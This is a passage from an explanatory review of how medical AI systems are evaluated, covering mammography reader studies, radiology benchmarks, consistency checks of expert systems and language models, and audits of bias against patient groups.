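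The pairs overruled 93 correct recalls by the program, but the program had not always located the cancer. Specialists had marked where the cancer was in 84 of these women. The program had marked the wrong place entirely in 36 of the 84, and had marked the cancer and nothing else in 24. Arbitration also removed most of the false alarms, raising specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%, slightly above the human arm's 96.5%.

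The AI arm was non-inferior in both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 percentage points for each. For sensitivity, 5 points is 36 of the 723 cancers. For specificity, it is about 2,200 healthy women recalled unnecessarily, on top of the roughly 1,600 in the human arm, so a program that more than doubled the number of false alarms could have passed. The results were much better than the margins required, so the wide margins don't matter here, but they would in a study with a result close to the limit.

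The stronger argument for the program is the time it saves. Even counting the women whose images the program could not process, people had to do 46% fewer first and second readings, though arbitrations rose by 53%. If one arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total reading time for the women in the study fell by about 40%.

### The reading room and the clinic

In the human arm, the pairs in Warren's study recalled 92.6% of the cancers found at the original screening, although the clinic had recalled all of them. Part of this drop would happen in any repeat reading, because a borderline cancer is in that group only if the clinic happened to recall it, and a second panel may not. People may also read differently when no patient depends on the decision, or when they know that the set contains more disease than usual.

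To limit the effect of changes in readers' behaviour, a study can have the same people read for both arms under the same conditions, so that any change affects both. It can also use the decisions that clinicians made at work, as Kelly and colleagues did. Randomised screening trials go further and let the program influence real care. MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* reports that the Google studies will inform EDITH, a prospective UK trial at 30 sites.

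Many reader studies also withhold information that clinicians normally use, particularly earlier images. Warren and colleagues found that in 60.0% of AI-arm arbitrations where the woman had earlier mammograms, readers said those images had changed their decision.

Kelly's figures suggest how much withholding earlier mammograms from readers could distort their comparison with the program. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammograms, the first reader flagged 11.8% and the program 7.1%. Among the other women, the published totals imply rates of about 4.5% and 6.4%. Earlier images don't account for the whole change, because first-time attenders differ in other ways, including age. Still, a study that hid those images could easily have shown the program raising fewer false alarms than radiologists in both groups. Studies can avoid this by giving readers whatever they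 would have at work, even if the program can't use it.

### One threshold against an average of readers

A program has an adjustable cut-off, while each radiologist has a personal one. Suppose a cautious radiologist finds 93% of cancers with a specificity of 75%, and a stricter colleague finds 70% with a specificity of 95%. They may be equally skilled but weigh missed cancers and false alarms differently. Their average sensitivity is 81.5% and their average specificity is 85%.

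A program with the same skill, set to a specificity of 85%, would find about 87% of the cancers if suspicion scores follow the usual bell curves. It would seem to beat the average radiologist by more than 5 percentage points, even though it is no better than either radiologist. Researchers can avoid this error by averaging the readers' AUCs or by comparing the program with each reader at that reader's own specificity.

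Researchers should also set the program's cut-off on separate data before the study, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the results will make the program look better than it is. Even a cut-off set in advance may need to be changed later. Kelly and colleagues ran the program silently at two screening services in 2023, with cut-offs based on older images. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had to change the cut-offs after about two weeks, although the program's AUC was as high as before.

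### Enriched test sets

Doctors found cancer at the original screening in fewer than 8 of every 1,000 women in Kelly's study. For a reader study to include 100 such cancers at that rate, each participant would have to read more than 13,000 mammograms. Researchers therefore enrich the set with cancer cases, as McKinney's team did.

Besides distorting the predictive values, enrichment may change how people read scans. Someone who expects cancer in one of every four scans is likely to look harder and recall patients more readily. Keeping the proportion secret helps a little, but how the researchers pick the cases matters more. If they draw at random from all the cancers and all the healthy patients, they can weight the results back to the natural rate. They can't do that if they pick interesting cases by hand.

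Some studies choose hard cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each had to name the most specific diagnosis from the image. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

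A month earlier, Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* (2025) reported on research in which the best general-purpose model was on par with expert radiologists. That study used quiz questions from the Radiological Society of North America and tested models older than GPT-5. Models can't have become much worse in a month, so the difference between the two results must come mainly from the tests.

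RadLE's cases somewhat favoured the radiologists. Two radiologists selected them and accepted only the kinds of case both had seen in recent practice, with one clear diagnosis that the image alone could support. This excluded cases that usually leave radiologists undecided. However, the radiologists tested did not have the patient's history or the rest of the scan, which they normally have. Like Microsoft's journal cases, RadLE included no healthy patients, so it could not measure false positives.

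### How far general-purpose models have caught up

Two months later the same laboratory tested a new Google model on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's API (59%, 52% and 60%).

The evidence about trainees is weaker than the title suggests. Only four took part, and the original analysis averaged their scores for each case, so it did not account for how the result might vary with different trainees. Their reported overall accuracy of 45% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2025 data. Datta and colleagues give the trainees' accuracy as 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which averages 56% over the 50 cases. The same calculation reproduces GPT-5's overall score. If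 56% is correct, Gemini had roughly matched the trainees. Either way, it was much less accurate than the radiologists.

The second version of the test has 200 cases and also tests whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, participants state their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know", which scores zero. A high-confidence answer earns full points if correct and loses as many if wrong.

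The maximum score is 2,000 points, so each case is worth up to 10. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it answered "I don't know" in half of those 80 cases, it would score 800 with the same number of correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7 points, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists, so most of the gap between radiologists and the best models seems to come from confident mistakes. According to The Decoder, open models and those trained specifically for medicine did much worse because they attempted almost every case and were often wrong. Accuracy may be the more relevant score for a program that drafts reports for a radiologist to check, but a patient who uploads a scan to a chatbot at home has nobody to catch its confident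 mistakes.

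## Checks of consistency and completeness made on the system itself

All the studies described so far compare a system's answers with those of doctors or with a known diagnosis. Developers can find some faults without either. If two rules in an expert system give opposite advice for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone who reads the rules closely can find the conflict. If a language model recommends a blood transfusion in one conversation and advises against it in the next, given the same description, it is unreliable whichever answer is better.

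### The 1982 rule checker

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that checks the rules of an expert system. Preece reports that it is generally believed to be the first tool of its kind. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe used it on ONCOCIN, which advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on chemotherapy. They argued that test cases were not enough, because even hundreds of them rarely guarantee that a set of rules is free of errors. A rule checker can also check rules before the expert system is complete enough to run a single case.

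The checker first sorts the rules into groups that set the same value in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it lists the facts that the rules use and makes a table of every possible combination of those facts. It then works out which rules apply to each combination and looks for four patterns:

- Conflict: two rules apply to the same situation and give different results.
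- Redundancy: two rules apply to the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers every situation it applies to.
- Missing rule: no rule applies to a situation that needs a result.

Suppose a small program decides whether a patient should have chemotherapy today. It uses two yes-or-no findings, fever and a low white blood cell count, and three invented rules:

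1. If the white cell count is low, delay treatment.
2. If the white cell count is low and the patient has a fever, delay treatment.
3. If the patient has no fever, give treatment.

| Fever | Low white cell count | Rules that apply | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 (delay), 2 (delay) | Redundancy, because rule 1 subsumes rule 2 |
| Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| No | Yes | 1 (delay), 3 (give) | Conflict |
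| No | No | 3 (give) | No problem |

Each rule looks sensible on its own. Someone who tested the program on one very sick patient and one fairly well patient would check only the first and last rows and find nothing wrong.

Suwa and colleagues give a real example in which seven ONCOCIN rules set the dose of one drug from three facts. Of the eight combinations in the table, one had a conflict, one had a redundancy, and two had no rule.

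Only a conflict is certain to be an error. ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that applied, so redundant rules did no harm unless somebody later edited one and forgot the other. With redundant rules, a program like MYCIN, which adds up evidence, would count the same evidence twice. A "missing" rule may concern a patient who can't exist, and *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, gives pregnant men as an example. An expert therefore had to decide which of the checker's results were real problems.

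The checker found rules that ONCOCIN's cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, mostly where someone had filed a rule under the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues don't say how many errors they found or whether ONCOCIN's advice improved as a result.

The method has two technical limits. The table doubles in size with each yes-or-no finding, so a group of rules that used 20 findings would need more than a million rows. The checker also examines each group separately, so it can't detect that two drugs recommended by different groups are dangerous together. Preece describes a later tool, EVA, that could find such clashes if its users listed the incompatible conclusions. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes another successor, which also looked for circular chains of rules.

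### Why a rule base can pass and still be wrong

The developer can easily repair the chemotherapy program by deleting rule 2, limiting rule 3 to patients with a normal white cell count, and adding a rule for patients who have a fever and a normal count. ONCOCIN's checker would have written the new rule's conditions and left its conclusion blank. If the developer fills in "give treatment", every patient gets exactly one answer and the program passes, even though it now recommends chemotherapy for patients with a fever, who may have an infection that the drugs would make worse.

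The repaired program also ignores kidney function. A checker of this kind would not detect the omission, because it builds its table from the facts that the rules already use. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter in a handbook on expert systems, describes an investment advice program with the same fault. Its rules are complete and consistent, but they use only the client's spare income and tolerance for risk, not debts or age.

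The handbook recommends asking several experts whether each important rule is true, with false statements mixed in so that they don't agree to everything. Four experts who were guessing would all say "true" only one time in 16, so the handbook treats four unanimous votes as reasonable support. A bigger worry than guessing is that four doctors who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistake. Also, judging by how often MYCIN's raters disagreed, many treatment rules would never get four unanimous votes.

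### Changing MYCIN's weights

Most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Specialists had chosen many of these factors by judgment. If the advice depended on whether a factor was 0.6 or 0.7, it would be only as reliable as their estimates.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a sensitivity analysis that William Clancey and Greg Cooper ran in 1979. A sensitivity analysis changes a program's assumptions to see how much its output changes. Clancey and Cooper rounded every weight from the original scale, which had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, to a much coarser scale and reran the ten cases from the blinded meningitis study.

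| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with different drugs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

With two steps, every weight became 0, 0.5 or 1. Apart from rules that were certain, the most common weights were around 0.2 and 0.8, so a large share of the weak evidence no longer counted and much of the strong evidence was treated as certain. MYCIN still prescribed the same drugs in seven of the ten cases. This might have surprised Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules and had insisted three years earlier that their weights mattered.

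MYCIN was this stable partly because its chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors in the weights had little chance to build up. It also helped that one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so a different list of suspected bacteria often leads to the same prescription. If MYCIN's job had been to name the organisms, the same experiment would have made it look much less stable.

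Ten cases can't rule out occasional changes. Stable advice may also be bad advice, since a program that prescribed penicillin for everyone would pass this test. The experiment does support the team's decision to concentrate on the content of the rules instead of fine-tuning the numbers.

### Rerunning old cases

A new rule that fixes one case can interact with older rules and cause an error in another. *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases and rerunning all of them after every change, which programmers call regression testing. This catches new errors only in the kinds of case that the library contains.

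The practice matters at least as much for a hospital that uses a commercial language model, because the supplier can change the model without telling anyone. *AI in respiratory care* tested six models, including ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, with the same questions on seven days and found no trend in the quality of the answers. A week is too short to show much about the effect of updates, which may be months apart.

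### Repeated runs of a language model

Because a language model has no medical rules to tabulate, researchers check its consistency by asking it the same question several times, or by changing something that should make no difference, and seeing whether the answer changes.

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but with commercial services it often doesn't, partly because tiny rounding errors depend on how many requests the computer is processing together. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a test that sent identical requests to 14 commercial services, at temperature zero where the service allowed it. On 49 fairly short requests, nine services changed their full output for at least 48. Only three gave identical output for every request within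 a day. By contrast, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, found that small models they ran on their own hardware were exactly reproducible at temperature zero.

A change of wording may not matter to the patient. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote exercise plans for six patients 20 times each and never produced the same text twice, but the meaning stayed much the same. It is therefore more useful to compare the decisions, and a simple measure is:

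run-to-run agreement = pairs of runs that match / all pairs of runs

Five runs make ten pairs. If four runs recommend a transfusion and one advises waiting, six of the ten pairs match, so agreement is 0.6. If the runs split three to two, agreement is 0.4. The average over many cases estimates how often two doctors who ask the same question would get the same advice. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a measure of this type because it doesn't depend on the number of runs, whereas the share of cases in which any run differs can only rise as researchers add runs.

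Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, gave six AI systems four short cases, each with a yes-or-no decision on which hospital doctors are known to differ. One was whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Each system answered each case five times, each time in a new conversation. Landon and colleagues measured the share of runs that gave the system's most common answer. This share was as low as 0.6, the minimum possible with five runs and two options. Tossing a coin would give an average of 0.69.

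Run-to-run agreement can also be calculated from their published results. Of the 24 combinations of system and case, 12 gave the same answer in all five runs, six had one dissenting run and six split three to two. Two runs agreed 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin tosses, so two doctors asking the same system the same question would get opposite advice about a quarter of the time. These figures come from only four cases, and the systems date from early 2025.

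Language models are usually much more consistent on exam questions. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer in all three runs for 94.2% of questions. Part of the reason may be that exam questions have one right answer, while Landon and colleagues chose cases that don't. That can't be the only reason, because *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that answers varied less on real cases of rare disease than on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

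An average score can hide these differences. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared how well a GPT system and a Gemini system used students' other answers to predict whether they would screen positive on a mental health questionnaire. When the researchers took each system's most common answer, the two scored almost the same (0.734 and 0.739 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Over ten repeats, however, the GPT system changed its answer for 23.6% of the 2,258 students and the Gemini system for 1.5%. Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to zero hardly helped.

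### Repeated runs of a system that acts

Consistency matters more when a system places orders itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which a language model looks up patients in a simulated record system and orders tests and drugs. They ran 50 tasks five times each on two small open models, at a low and a higher temperature, and compared the orders.

At the higher temperature, the larger model placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28 the code, value or dose differed. At the low temperature, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks, but their clinical content was always the same. Most of the differences came from orders sent to the wrong part of the record system.

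The benchmark's pass-or-fail mark missed much of this variation between runs. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the model failed all five runs but did different things in each. For a hospital, ordering nothing and ordering the wrong dose are quite different failures. The models were far weaker than those a company would sell today, so the percentages don't apply to current products. The scoring problem would still affect any model that the benchmark marks only once per task.

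### Consistently wrong

One of Landon's cases was a man recovering from pneumonia whose blood test showed a slight decline in kidney function. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending him home in all five runs, a perfect score for consistency. Keeping him in hospital might have been defensible, but in every run the model based its advice on a misapplied definition of acute kidney injury.

The sleep medicine study shows how often models are consistently wrong. Across nine models, about 96% of the results were either right in all three runs or wrong in all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong every time on five of the 197 questions, and Llama 3 on 57. A doctor who checked one of those 57 answers by asking Llama 3 again would only have become more confident in a wrong answer. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, though disagreement is a useful warning.

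Asking a different model is a better check, but models may learn the same mistakes from similar text. In two of Landon's four cases, the six systems split three to three, so a doctor who consulted them all would at least have seen that the decision was close.

Cohen's kappa suits agreement between doctors, but it can mislead when used to check a model's consistency across repeated runs. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* tested whether models could find tubes and catheters on chest X-rays. Two of the models reported in every run that no patient had a certain type of heart catheter. Their answers were perfectly consistent, but the study gives a kappa of 0. Kappa is distorted when one answer is very common, and this is an extreme case. Such a model would miss every catheter of that type, which neither the perfect consistency nor the kappa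 of 0 shows.

### Altered questions

Researchers can reword a question, reorder its answer options, add an irrelevant detail or translate it. None of these should change the system's answer, so a different answer reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right one. Researchers can test for group bias similarly, by changing a patient's race or sex.

*GAPS* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinical questions with altered wording. The model was moderately robust, and its score fell most on the questions that required the most inference. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five recent models on the same 100 questions in English and Turkish. Half the questions were new, which separates the effect of language from the effect of prior exposure to the questions. The study also tested for equivalence, which requires evidence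 that any difference is small.

The best-known alteration replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them, and six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68.

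| Model | Original questions correct | Altered questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both forms, so the decline suggests that models rely on familiar patterns. This is probably part of the explanation, but the altered question is also harder. A model can answer the original by finding the best option, but to answer "none" it has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Exam questions often ask for the "most appropriate" step, and the second-best option may be quite reasonable. Only 68 of the 100 questions passed the clinician's check, which suggests that "none" was often debatable.

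The test also lacked a control, because "None" was correct in all 68 altered questions and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark about predicting how conversations will go, also included questions where another option was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "none of the above" in 93% to 99% of the questions where that answer was right, depending on the subject area, and in at most 4% of those where it was wrong.

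That result comes from outside medicine, but it suggests that the large declines of 2025 may not apply to current models. Bedi's data also suggest this, since the two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined the least. As late as March 2026, *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) listed the test as future work for GPT-5.

### Whether doctors would pass the same tests

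No clinicians answered Bedi's altered questions or Landon's repeated ones. Doctors might also score lower when the familiar answer is removed from the options, so without a human baseline it is unknown whether DeepSeek-R1's drop of 9 percentage points is worse than theirs would be.

Doctors differ in their judgments. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted the same 30 written cases into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference standard ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.15 to 0.93, and five of the 11 language models did at least as well as the clinicians as a group. No clinician was wrong by two levels, but several models were.

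This compares different doctors, while a repeated run compares a model with itself. The equivalent test would show one doctor the same case twice. Something like this happened by accident in the MYCIN study, when some raters marked identical treatments differently. A deliberate test would need weeks between the two readings, with the details somewhat disguised, because a doctor may remember the case and repeat the earlier answer. A fresh conversation with a language model normally carries nothing over from earlier ones, so the model's inconsistency is much easier to measure.

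## Tests for bias against groups of patients

A program can give accurate and stable answers on average and still work less well for some groups of patients. Researchers look for this bias in two ways. In a subgroup audit, they run the program on real patients and compare its error rates and calibration between groups, such as men and women. In a changed-identity test, they present the same case several times, changing only the patient's sex, race, income or housing, and check whether the recommendation changes.

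An audit can show that one group fares worse, but it often can't show why. A test that changes only the patient's stated identity isolates the effect of that identity, but it can't detect that a program reads one group's scans less accurately.

### A program that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known subgroup audit examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected everyone who scored above the 97th percentile.

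At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The program did not use race, but the label it was trained to predict, medical costs, caused the bias. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system contributed to the difference.

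The team found the program's bias only when they compared its scores with how ill patients were. An audit of costs alone would have missed it, because the scores were about equally well calibrated to costs for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

The team then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it. This raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program probably couldn't achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses and a program has to predict them. The team also trained new programs on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained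 to predict active chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the program to predict a mixture of health and cost, still without using race as an input, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

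Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained image classifiers on three public collections totalling 707,626 X-rays. They measured how often each classifier labelled a sick patient as healthy. In the largest collection, this error was more common for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often even more common for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

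The same groups had fewer false alarms. The team concluded that the classifiers called these patients healthy too often, since a classifier that was worse at reading their X-rays would have produced more false alarms as well as more missed disease. But using a single cut-off for all patients would produce some of this pattern if a group has less disease and the classifier gives its members lower scores. Far fewer of the under-20s were sick, for example. Although the classifier missed disease more often in young patients, it was more likely to be right when it cleared one of them than when it cleared an older patient.

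The classifiers were given only the images, but images can contain information that doctors don't see. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes research in which models identified patients' self-reported race from several types of scan, even when the images were too degraded for experts to recognise as medical. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and the accompanying reports. They used its internal representation of 480 X-rays to predict race and identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists did barely better than chance.

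Developers therefore can't rule out racial bias by withholding race from a program. But the result does not show that CheXzero uses race when it diagnoses. Finding out whether it does requires a closer study of its errors.

### Labels taken from past care

Doctors' biases can get into the reference standard. For most of the X-rays in these collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists miss disease more often in one group, a larger share of that group's sick patients will be labeled healthy.

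Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors recorded it in 90 people in the first group and 70 in the second. If a program flags exactly the patients whom the doctors diagnosed, an audit that compares it with the doctors' records would find no gap between the groups. The program's measured sensitivity would be 100% in both, although its true sensitivity would be 90% in the first group and 70% in the second.

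Researchers can reduce this problem by using measurements that depend less on a doctor's judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared blood pressure and blood tests as well as diagnoses, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease than white patients with the same score. But these measurements exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

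An audit might require a given score to mean the same risk in every group (calibration), or it might require a program to miss the same share of sick people and raise false alarms for the same share of healthy people in every group. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Loftus, Russell and colleagues describe a dispute about a US program that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Journalists objected that its error rates differed by race, and the company replied that its scores were calibrated. Both could be right, because when groups have different rates of the predicted outcome, only a program that makes no errors can meet both requirements.

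A hypothetical medical program gives each patient a high or a low score. In both groups, 55% of high scorers and 5% of low scorers have the disease, so the program has the same calibration in both.

| | Group A (1,000 people, 20% diseased) | Group B (1,000 people, 10% diseased) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 300, of whom 165 are diseased (55%) | 100, of whom 55 are diseased (55%) |
| Low score | 700, of whom 35 are diseased (5%) | 900, of whom 45 are diseased (5%) |
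| Sensitivity | 165/200 = 82.5% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Specificity | 665/800 = 83% | 855/900 = 95% |

If doctors investigate everyone with a high score, they will miss 17.5% of the sick people in group A and 45% of those in group B. This difference can arise even when nothing is wrong with the scores. Group B has less disease, so a larger share of its patients, and of its sick patients, have low scores.

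Equal error rates rule out equal calibration in turn, because an alarm is less often right where the disease is rarer. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both groups, an alarm would be right 69% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. The general reason is:

odds of disease after an alarm = odds before the alarm × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With equal error rates, the last part of the formula is the same for both groups. The odds before the alarm differ (1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B), so the odds afterwards must differ too.

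An auditor therefore has to decide which requirement matters more for the program's use. If a doctor will tell patients their risk, the same estimate should correspond to the same actual risk in every group. If the program sets the order in which patients are seen, the use that worried Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the share of sick people it misses in each group may matter more.

### How few patients a subgroup may contain

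Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity, and a large study may include very few of them from a small group. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* used a large set of hospital scans to test a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Some ethnic groups had fewer than five positive cases, too few for a meaningful test. If a program found all four cases in such a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 40% to 100%.

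The next table is for a hypothetical group that makes up 4% of the patients in a study. In this group, 5% of patients have the disease, and the program flags 90% of those who do.

| Patients in the study | Patients in the group | Diseased patients in the group | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 82% to 95% |
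| 250,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 87% to 92% |

If an AI system's true sensitivity is 85% for a small group and 90% for everyone else, researchers would need about 400 diseased patients from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That would take about 200,000 patients in all if 1 in 500 is a diseased member of the group, though researchers could deliberately recruit more patients from small groups instead. A study that compares groups should therefore report the number of diseased patients in each.

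### Changing only the patient's identity

Language models suit the second design because a researcher can edit a written case in seconds. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real according to TechTarget. Nine models received each case in 32 versions, one of which gave no identity, and produced more than 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced imaging more often when the patient had a high income.

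These differences varied greatly in size. The study's smaller preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for one with no stated identity. Llama 3.1 70B rated Black patients only 2.7% more urgent. With 432,000 answers, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

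A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), found almost no effect of race or sex on pain treatment. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations and collected 58,080 responses to six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They compared patients of four races and both sexes with a White man, and either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name.

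In the main study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 clinician-written cases, nearly every difference in the models' pain ratings was demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, but it still showed that 229 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were below 10 percentage points. A less strict correction left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients.

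Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when the patient stayed the same. On their own cases, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs when they changed only the random seed, and in 19.3% when they changed both the seed and the patient's stated identity. Without the first figure, readers could mistake the second for the effect of identity alone. Young and Matthews cite an earlier audit in which demographic descriptions changed 20.3% of six models' exam answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their answers when the description stays the same.

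Testing only one name per group can also mislead. Gemma rated pain 0.133 points higher for patients in the other seven groups than for "Greg Baker", but only 0.010 points higher than for "Todd Walsh", another White man. A study that used only Greg Baker could have mistaken an effect of the name for an effect of race. Collecting more responses would not have solved this, and it can't make up for having too few cases either. With six cases, the smallest possible p value is 2/64, or 0.031, which occurs when all six differ in the same direction. That is too large to remain significant after correction for seven comparisons.

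The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues found some of their largest effects for homelessness and sexual or gender identity, which Young and Matthews did not test. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit that found harmful changes when a patient was homeless or had a psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. Still, race and sex may matter in other tasks or models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested women needed less pain medication.

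A model can pass a changed-identity test while recommending poor treatment for everyone. Llama 3.2 3B gave each of the six cases the same pain rating regardless of who the patient was. On the other 50 cases, it chose the high opioid dose in at least 93% of its answers, although the clinician's reference answer was always the low dose.

### Whether doctors show the same gaps

Doctors treat groups differently too. Young and Matthews describe a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. That gap of 11 percentage points is larger than almost any difference the models could have had in how often they offered an opioid. But the comparison is rough, because the patients were different and no doctor answered the models' cases.

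*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested two chatbots in 2023 on 19 written cases previously given to clinicians. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for White women but not for Black or Hispanic women. The researchers kept only the first answer to each version of a case, so some differences may have been random.

Yang and colleagues compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on the same 666 chest X-rays. The model's accuracy was similar to or better than the radiologists' on three findings. However, the rate at which it missed disease differed more between groups of patients than the radiologists' rate did, particularly between White men and Black women.

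The study reports p values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far smaller than a test on 666 images could justify. The team probably treated 1,000 random resamplings of the images as if they were separate observations. About 5% of patients in the full collection the images came from are Black. If the test set was similar, it had roughly 36 images of Black patients and 15 of Black women, and not all of them had the disease in question. The finding that the model was more biased than radiologists is plausible but needs a much larger test.

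Doctors may also fail to correct a biased program. In the hospital Obermeyer studied, doctors could review patients with moderately high scores and decide whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### When a difference is medically justified

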